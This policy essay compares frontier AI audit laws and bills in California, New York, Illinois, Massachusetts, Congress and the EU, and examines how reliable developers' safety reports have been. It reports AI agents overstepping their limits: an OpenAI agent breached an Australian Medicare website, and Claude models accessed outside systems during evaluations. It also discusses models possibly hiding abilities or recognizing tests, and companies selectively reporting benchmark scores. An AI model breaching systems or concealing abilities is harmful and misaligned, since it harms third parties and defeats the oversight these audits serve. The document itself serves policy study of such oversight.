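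CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association (CCIA and SIIA, 2026) repeated CCIA's objection in Massachusetts, largely word for word. They added that small businesses and startups were least able to bear the burden. But the audit requirement they opposed also applied only to large frontier developers, so it would affect small companies indirectly at most.

The groups are right that the field isn't standardized, and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also says that technical standards are lacking. CCIA's other claim, that no credible assessors exist, is much weaker. A year before these letters, METR's review helped OpenAI improve an important test, although reviewing a method is different from auditing a company's compliance with a law.

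*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to prepare, and that the law itself will encourage people to develop auditing skills and standards. The market also doesn't need to be large, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs. BSA still has a point about quality, because a legal requirement will attract bad auditors as well as good ones.

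The objections are also hard to satisfy together. BSA worries that the state will settle on methods too early, while NetChoice complains that the Illinois law doesn't define any. If lawmakers require an outside check but leave the choice of tests open, they avoid writing a bad test into law but create the uncertainty NetChoice describes. Only waiting for standards to mature would fully meet both objections, and none of the letters gives a date for that.

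The letters argue that the verifiers aren't ready, but none argues that developers' published results are reliable. The laws they oppose also demand much less than re-certification. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), for example, reports that the audits covered by the California bills examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A letter from BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and others a year earlier came closer to addressing whether releases should wait. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the letter's objection to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime" in New York.

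### Companies that support audits

The largest developers have taken different positions from these groups. OpenAI is a member of BSA, but it endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 about two weeks after BSA's letter against SB 813. Lehane writes that a recent jump in AI capabilities led the company to reconsider some bills it had not previously supported. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law.

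OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a tougher proposal in Massachusetts. The state Senate's bill would require an annual compliance audit and outside reviews of a model's catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people from the dangers that worried lawmakers. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

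In September, Lehane listed the "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI supported, but said the company would prefer any requirement for independent technical assessments to come from the federal government. OpenAI is therefore more willing to accept outside checks on whether it follows its own rules than frequent state-mandated reviews of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic supports both, but the Massachusetts bill would not let the state use the findings to halt AI development, so even Anthropic's position there doesn't require developers to delay a model until its test results have been verified.

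## The case for accepting reports first and auditing them later

A developer's safety results can count as soon as they are published and still be checked later. Supporters call this "trust but verify", a phrase that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used for the principles it recommended to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends the approach and explains how California could make it work.

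### The argument for "trust but verify"

Governments face what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that writes detailed rules now may get stuck with bad ones, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They conclude that a first law should mainly produce evidence for later laws. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law should let them design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies should have the power to check these disclosures.

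If a regulator accepts reports first, it doesn't need a good test on the first day, as it would if it had to approve each release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but describes it as an open technical problem, because evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure are very hard to build. A regulator that had to base every release decision on such tests would make many mistakes, both approving unsafe systems and blocking safe ones. If it only collected results for the first few years, it could learn which tests predicted real problems.

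Mandatory disclosure also makes penalties more useful, because without it there would be no false statement to punish. When the law requires a company to publish a score, a whistleblower or prosecutor can later compare that score with the company's logs.

People with different politics accept some version of this argument. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building up evidence.

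The argument for accepting reports first depends heavily on the later audits. If companies choose their own tests and leave out awkward results, ten years of disclosures will give lawmakers a large but misleading body of evidence. A government that accepts these reports without verifying them may even end up worse informed than one that knows it has no data.

Singer and colleagues admit that the system for checking reports is not ready. They write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say the state's current law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its release, which is closer to the verify-first position than their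 slogan implies.

Since doing this work, some of the people involved have moved to organizations with a stake in the subject. One author now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under the state's law. A member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

### What the first state laws check

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Those are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish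 a report with each new model that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires developers to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

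Singer and colleagues write that this approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That overstates what SB 53 does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to check whether they keep them. The state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

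Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, prohibit the release of a dangerous model or create a dedicated regulator. The state can punish a false report it learns about, but nobody has the job of looking for one. The analysis attributes these gaps to politics, since stronger provisions had already failed in California. Two later California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the auditors.

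New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much the same model. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement. The Act requires faster incident reports, within 72 hours, and sets higher penalties for repeat violations. Neither provision helps anyone discover a wrong test result before an incident happens.

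Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The annual audits it requires, which the trade groups opposed, start in January 2028. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which the law firm wrote shortly before the signing, notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits.

Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed more frequent checks. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which revises the draft's section on advanced AI. The Massachusetts Senate passed its own provision the same month. The European Union's AI Act is older and gives a public authority much stronger powers.

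| Law or bill | Companies covered | Subject of the check | Frequency | Does release wait? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | No routine check; the state can follow up incidents and tips | No schedule | Only for the developer's own report | $1 million per violation |
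| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027) | Largely as in California | No routine check, after legislators removed the annual audit | No schedule | Only for the developer's own report | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Largely as in California | Whether the company follows its own framework and the disclosure rules | Yearly from January 2028 | Only for the developer's own report | $3 million for a repeat violation |
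| Great American AI Act (discussion draft of June 2026, since revised) | Large developers, defined largely as in the state laws | Compliance with the act, and whether the company's safeguards are adequate | Every six months, by a licensed verifier | Only for the developer's own report | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026; in committee in September) | Audits: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed verifiers: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Audits: compliance with the company's framework. Verifiers: whether its safeguards are adequate | Audits yearly; verifiers' reports at least every six months | Only for the developer's own report, unless the government suspends the model | $1 million per violation per day |
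| Massachusetts Senate provision (in conference committee in December 2026) | Large frontier developers | Compliance, and separately how dangerous the models are | Compliance yearly; danger at least every 120 days | No | The amendment that added the checks sets no fine of its own |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (Commission powers in force since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The company's own evaluations; outside evaluations under the code, with exceptions; the Commission may run its own | Before release and through the model's life; no fixed schedule for the Commission | For the company's own assessment, but not for official approval | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

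Most of the American comparisons in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The revenue threshold for Massachusetts is less certain. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives $500 million for what appears to be an earlier version of the bill.

None of these laws and bills requires a company to wait for a verifier to reissue its results. The American ones require a developer to publish its own report before or when it releases a model, so the report counts immediately for release purposes.

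### Passing an audit without repeating a test

As Ryan explains, the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires, rather than whether its model is dangerous.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before every release, staff will run a virology test, record the score and get a named executive to sign off. They run the test on a version of the model that refuses half the questions. The score is low, the executive signs off and the company releases the model. An auditor could confirm that the company took every promised step and report full compliance. The result would still be a false pass, because nobody repeated the test with a version that answered the questions.

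Such an audit can still find important failures. A company under pressure to launch might skip a test it had promised to run, and an auditor with access to its records should notice. The audit could also expose some selective reporting if the framework named the tests in advance. But companies write their own frameworks, so an annual compliance audit could encourage them to promise less. A vague promise to conduct "appropriate testing" is much easier to keep than a promise to run five named tests and publish all the scores.

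The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would deal with some of this. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Each company would have to explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess its risks, and publish the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment it conducts under the framework. The bill would also prohibit a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in its report on a model. Publishing only the lowest of several noisy scores might well break that rule. But the bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a prosecutor would probably need the unpublished runs to prove the case.

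For the largest developers, the bill adds a licensed verifier that must judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This goes well beyond checking compliance, but it is also a difficult judgment for an auditor to make. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of a pandemic.

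Even this verifier doesn't have to re-run the company's tests. Applicants for a license must explain which benchmarks and methods they would use, and they would get access to the company's records, staff and systems. A good verifier could use that access to repeat an important evaluation, but a cheaper one could read the documents and write an opinion. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings of a verifier's earlier assessment, not the scores in a system card.

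The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment dated the day before the Senate's vote, comes closer to checking whether a developer's result is right. It requires large developers to publish a risk report, update it at least every 180 days, and include enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. The report must also cover models that the company uses only internally, if they are materially more capable than anything it has released. This would close a gap in rules that apply only to release.

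An outside evaluator would then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk. It would also review the company's report for completeness, rigor and unjustified redactions, and state whether it disagreed with any claims. The company would have to give the evaluator access to its most capable models, answer reasonable questions and link to the published findings.

Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, describes the provision as requiring evaluators to test the most capable models. That is probably the amendment's purpose, but its list of what an evaluation must include doesn't require the evaluator to run a test. An evaluator could arguably comply with a record check like METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Such a check can't show that a model would have scored higher with better tools or more attempts. Explicitly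 requiring at least one independent test for each type of risk would remove the ambiguity.

The European Union has the most direct route to a new test. Article 55 of its AI Act makes providers of the most capable models evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following the accompanying voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception could matter a lot while there are few good evaluators.

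Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself when a company's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can therefore repeat a developer's test or design a better one, but it isn't required to do either for any particular model. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an American executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary process for some developers to share models with the government before release.

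### Who supports the Massachusetts provision

State Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the provision, says AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards while supporting innovation (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

Anthropic supports the audit provision, while OpenAI would prefer states to follow Illinois. Google also disagrees with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The trade groups CCIA and SIIA oppose the audits and doubt that credible auditors exist.

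According to Ryan, Anthropic has called for stricter state laws for as long as there is no federal standard. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation's Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) identifies Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, as its spokesman on the bill. Anthropic may also have a commercial reason to support the rule. It already publishes risk reports and lets METR review them, so the rule would raise its costs less than those of a competitor that does neither. This doesn't make the rule bad, since a general requirement would address Brundage and colleagues' worry about voluntary audits.

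OpenAI's main argument is that differences between state rules cause trouble without making anyone safer. Its representative Donnie Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". This is partly right, since a company could end up paying several auditors to answer slightly different questions about the same framework. But the annual compliance audits in Massachusetts and Illinois are similar, and one auditor could probably do most of the work for both. The main difference is the review every 120 days, which a company could object to even if it understood exactly what the review requires.

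OpenAI also objects that the reviews would delay protective cybersecurity models. The law's text gives this objection limited support, because a developer can release a model before an evaluation is finished. The reviews could still delay a release indirectly if the same safety staff had to prepare the launch and answer an evaluator's questions. A company might also hold back a model if it expected a bad public report, although the law is arguably meant to have that effect.

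Companies could update their risk reports every 180 days, but evaluations would have to take place at least every 120 days, so an evaluator might review the same report twice. The second review could still be useful if the company had released a new model in the meantime. Otherwise, matching the two intervals would save work without losing much.

The provision may not become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and Mendelsohn reports that the House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2, contains no rules for frontier AI. A six-member conference committee that includes Finegold has been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. The bill was still unresolved on December 3, and it will expire unless both chambers agree on a final version by January 5, 2027, when the session ends. Under the amendment, audits and evaluations would start on January 1, four days before that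 deadline.

### What happens after a bad finding

A result is provisional only if somebody can withdraw it. The Massachusetts evaluator could report that a company had badly underestimated the danger of its model, and the company could keep selling the model the next day. Customers and insurers might react, and prosecutors might find evidence of a false statement, but the developer's result would still count for release purposes.

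The FRONTIER Act has a much fuller procedure for withdrawing approval. If a licensed verifier learns something that invalidates its earlier approval, it must send a supplemental report to the government and the company within seven days. The company then has seven days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, its release or its use inside the company.

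This procedure is the nearest American equivalent to accepting a result now and withdrawing it later. However, an inadequate safeguard alone doesn't trigger its emergency power, which requires an imminent catastrophe. If a verifier concluded that a company's biology tests were too weak to support its claims but couldn't say that disaster was close, the company would still have to respond and publish a version of the findings.

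The EU has a lower bar for acting. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies. A 3% fine on a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the $3 million maximum in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties fall in between and could reach $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

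Timing matters as much as the power to act. If checks come at fixed intervals and a company releases a model on a random day, the model will be on the market for half an interval, on average, before the next check. That is about six months with annual audits, three months with six-monthly reports, and two months with evaluations every 120 days. In Massachusetts, the public might wait another 30 days to read the report.

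Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous despite its pass, does harm at a rate of *r* per day if it is dangerous, and stays on the market for *T* days before a check that leads to its withdrawal. If the check always works, the expected harm before withdrawal is

*p* × *r* × *T*.

Moving from annual checks to checks every 120 days would cut this by about two-thirds. But if nobody can withdraw the model, *T* depends on the company and not on the audit schedule. More frequent checks also don't help with a disaster in the first week or a model whose weights are already public.

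Companies now release models faster than most of these schedules allow. An auditor who visited Anthropic every December would have found Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all at once, two of them already superseded. The auditor could learn much about how the company runs its tests, which changes slowly, but would arrive too late to affect most decisions about individual models.

A check triggered by a new release would fit better. The FRONTIER Act allows this, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model, and the verifier's work is supposed to be ongoing. The Massachusetts amendment requires a company to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing a risk report, but a new model doesn't by itself trigger that deadline.

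Supporters of outside auditing mostly welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan's office collected their comments in *What They're Saying*, so the selection is favorable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but thought it would be hard to pass. AVERI, Brundage's institute, called it the strongest federal proposal so far. It still wanted clearer auditing provisions and a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

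That last request matters because a federal law could reduce checking before it increased it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best* explains that the bill would override new state laws on outside auditing and incident reporting. But licensed verifiers wouldn't start immediately, because the government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier only within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. The bill's separate compliance audits would start within a year of enactment. According to Stan, the Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies.

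LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act and showed it still pending in committee in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Illinois's annual audits would then remain the only regular outside check that an American state requires of these companies, unless Massachusetts acts first.

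## How reliable developers' published results have been

Outside checks are more useful if developers' own results are often wrong or misleading. The clearest cases involve capability scores, such as chatbot rankings and results on hard mathematics problems, because outsiders can sometimes reproduce them. Although these aren't safety tests, a company can use the same methods to make a model look more able or less dangerous, so the cases help show what a verifier should look for.

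### Fabrication

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a leading AI developer inventing a safety result. METR, which saw unpublished material behind Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly.

This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have seen the records behind very few results. A common rule of thumb in statistics is that if something never happens in *n* independent checks, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If verifiers read the logs for 20 randomly chosen results and found nothing invented, the fabrication rate could still be as high as about 15%. It would take about 300 clean checks to lower that limit to 1%. Real checks also aren't random, because a company that volunteers its logs is probably more honest than one that doesn't.

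A developer also has little need to invent a number when it can run a test many times and choose which result to publish.

### Selective reporting

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from contests between pairs. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a visitor prefers the first is

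1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models, let a few favored companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The ranking method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and a company breaks that assumption when it withholds its lower scores. The study was led by researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

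The researchers simulated the effect and found that testing ten variants raised a company's best score by about 100 points. They then entered several private variants of their own on the real site, where even a small number produced large gains. A company could move up the rankings this way even if its variants were identical or nearly identical.

The site's operators replied that they had publicly described their policy on private testing since March 2024, and that it made no sense to list scores for models nobody could use. They also argued that a released model keeps collecting new votes, so any advantage from early luck soon fades. A researcher at Google DeepMind disputed the paper's count and said that Google had sent only one version of its Gemma 3 model for private testing.

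A developer that tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score can inflate its result through luck alone. Suppose it has ten equally good variants, and noise in the test gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score would be about 3 points too high.

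The same method can make a hazard look smaller. Suppose a higher score now means more danger, the company's threshold is 50, and the model's true average is 52. A single run has a 16% chance of falling below the threshold. The lowest of ten runs averages about 49 and has an 82% chance of falling below it.

| Runs or equal variants | Average gain from publishing the highest score | Chance that the lowest score falls below the danger threshold |
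|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 29% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 58% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 82% |
| 27 | 4.0 points | 99% |

Most of the 100-point gain in the simulation probably comes from real differences between variants rather than luck. In this simple model, luck alone would produce a gain that large from ten variants only if chance moved scores by a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is more than random voting is likely to produce once a model has thousands of votes. The operators' point about new votes doesn't help much in that case, because the chosen variant really is better at winning votes, though it may not be better at anything else.

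*The Leaderboard Illusion* could count private variants because the contests took place on a website the developers didn't run. Developers mostly run safety tests on their own computers, so outsiders can't make the same count. Medicine had a similar problem when companies could publish their favorable drug trials and leave out the others.

Some developers publish facts that make them look bad. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes several such disclosures from the report Anthropic published in August 2026. For example, the company disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run and had let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures are decent evidence of candor, though readers still can't tell what the company might have left out.

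### Undisclosed test conditions

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, high enough for second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta mentioned this only in small print in its announcement. The model that people could download later ranked 32nd on the site.

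The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted was customized, and they tightened their rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Its head of generative AI denied a separate rumor that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not lead the Llama team and had fallen out with the company over its direction, but he was well placed to hear what had happened. His statement is about the closest thing on the public record to an insider admitting to cheating, and it concerns capability scores rather than safety results.

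OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. No other model had passed 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI ran the test itself, and o3 scored about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI had given the model more computing time or better tools, or had used a different subset of the problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, so it differed from the one in the December demonstration. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. Neither organization appears to have published a false number, but for four months the public had a headline score for a version of o3 that was never released.

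Somebody found each gap by re-running the test on the released model. A mismatch like this would be more serious in a safety test, where a low score from a weaker version could help justify releasing a stronger one. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives two accounts of which snapshot its biology scores came from, which leaves some room for doubt about whether the tested version matched the released one.

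Even when a company states its conditions, readers can easily compare scores that don't mean the same thing. Epoch AI gathered results from about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how often a model solves a puzzle on a single attempt. On a similar set of puzzles, OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt would score 20% by the first rule and about 93% by the second (1 − 0.8¹²). OpenAI discloses its rule, so a careful reader can allow for it, but someone who sees only the two percentages might conclude that one model is nearly five times as capable as the other.

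### Late and missing reports

In 2025, several companies released models before publishing their safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later, saying it had considered the first release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said it didn't publish one because the model wasn't at the frontier. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and didn't publish a model card until August, although one of its advisers said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

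A verifier can't check a report that doesn't exist, but a missing report is easy to spot and simple to prohibit. Releasing a new frontier model before its report could now break the law in California, because SB 53 requires the two to come out together.

A rule about release reports helps much less with incidents, because the developer may not know that one has happened. News of an incident can also take a long time to come out, as it did after OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then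 hacked into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the website | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
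| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the website has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for not finding the breach in the first 54 days. Its staff found it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", too many for anyone to read by hand. The next 29 days are much harder to defend because the company already knew about the breach. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to California, though this breach might not meet the law's definition.

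OpenAI added to the delay by reporting the breach to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The agency was slow too, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and how the company had reported the breach. OpenAI replied that it had notified the organizations and was giving them technical information. In its earlier email, it had said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

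The breach was important evidence about how OpenAI's agents behave without safeguards, although it wasn't a test result. Most outsiders who tried to judge those agents over the summer didn't have that evidence.

### Honest errors

Developers make many ordinary mistakes. Anthropic, for example, has corrected minor mistakes about its ARC-AGI-1 training data and Fable 5's effort level. A more serious mistake affected the company's search for its own security incidents.

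In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during hacking evaluations. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the cases by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts.

That search was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were collecting transcripts to share with METR in August found another set of tests that had also had internet access, and in it a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four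 incidents and no others as serious.

Nobody seems to have hidden the fourth incident. Anthropic had wanted to publish quickly and relied on a search that wasn't thorough enough. Having to assemble the records for an outsider led its staff to find the gap before METR had read the new transcripts. A record check can therefore improve a company's results before the verifier starts work.

Companies can also get the facts right and explain them too favorably. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the hacking incidents were best explained by the setup error and were not evidence that the model had misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, criticized the letter, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic later backed away from the letter's explanation. According to Mowshowitz, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company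 could have handled the letter better. The setup error explains how Claude could reach real systems, but it doesn't settle why Claude attacked them or whether it had noticed that they were real.

Anthropic also took a long time to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, notes that the company disclosed the eleven-month gap and, as a result, revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This matters more than a small error in a test score because Anthropic relies on such filters to manage the dangerous abilities that its tests reveal. Its conclusion about risk could have been too optimistic even if all its test results were correct.

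### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

A developer can report accurate numbers and still claim more than those numbers support. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described "a leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and said the model had found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and browser. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the risks. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many people in cybersecurity had reacted much more calmly.

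Epoch AI tested the claim against the public evidence that June, treating the two abilities separately. For exploiting known flaws, it combined the benchmark scores into a single index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval was wide, at three to 13 months, but even the low end is a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. The UK's AISI also found a step up in its tests.

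Part of the dispute came from a mix-up over versions. Some testers had used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April. Several of the first benchmarks used to compare the models were also too easy to show a difference between them. The skeptics who saw little difference had therefore read their results correctly, but those results came from the weaker version or from tests that were too easy.

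The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. The new model's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

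Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws therefore held up well, but its claim of a leap in finding them remained unproven. The check was useful and required no special access. But it wasn't fully independent of developers, because the index used some scores from their system cards and some of their own benchmarks.

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's reassuring conclusions about risk but has found the company's arguments for them too weak. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also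 counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, the company overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A strict rule that results count only when verified would be hard to apply here. It isn't obvious what should have counted, because METR endorsed the conclusion but rejected the argument for it.

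Anthropic's next report, in August, raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown and general kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. The company acknowledges several weaknesses in this case. For example, models might hide more ability, or recognize tests more often, than it thinks.

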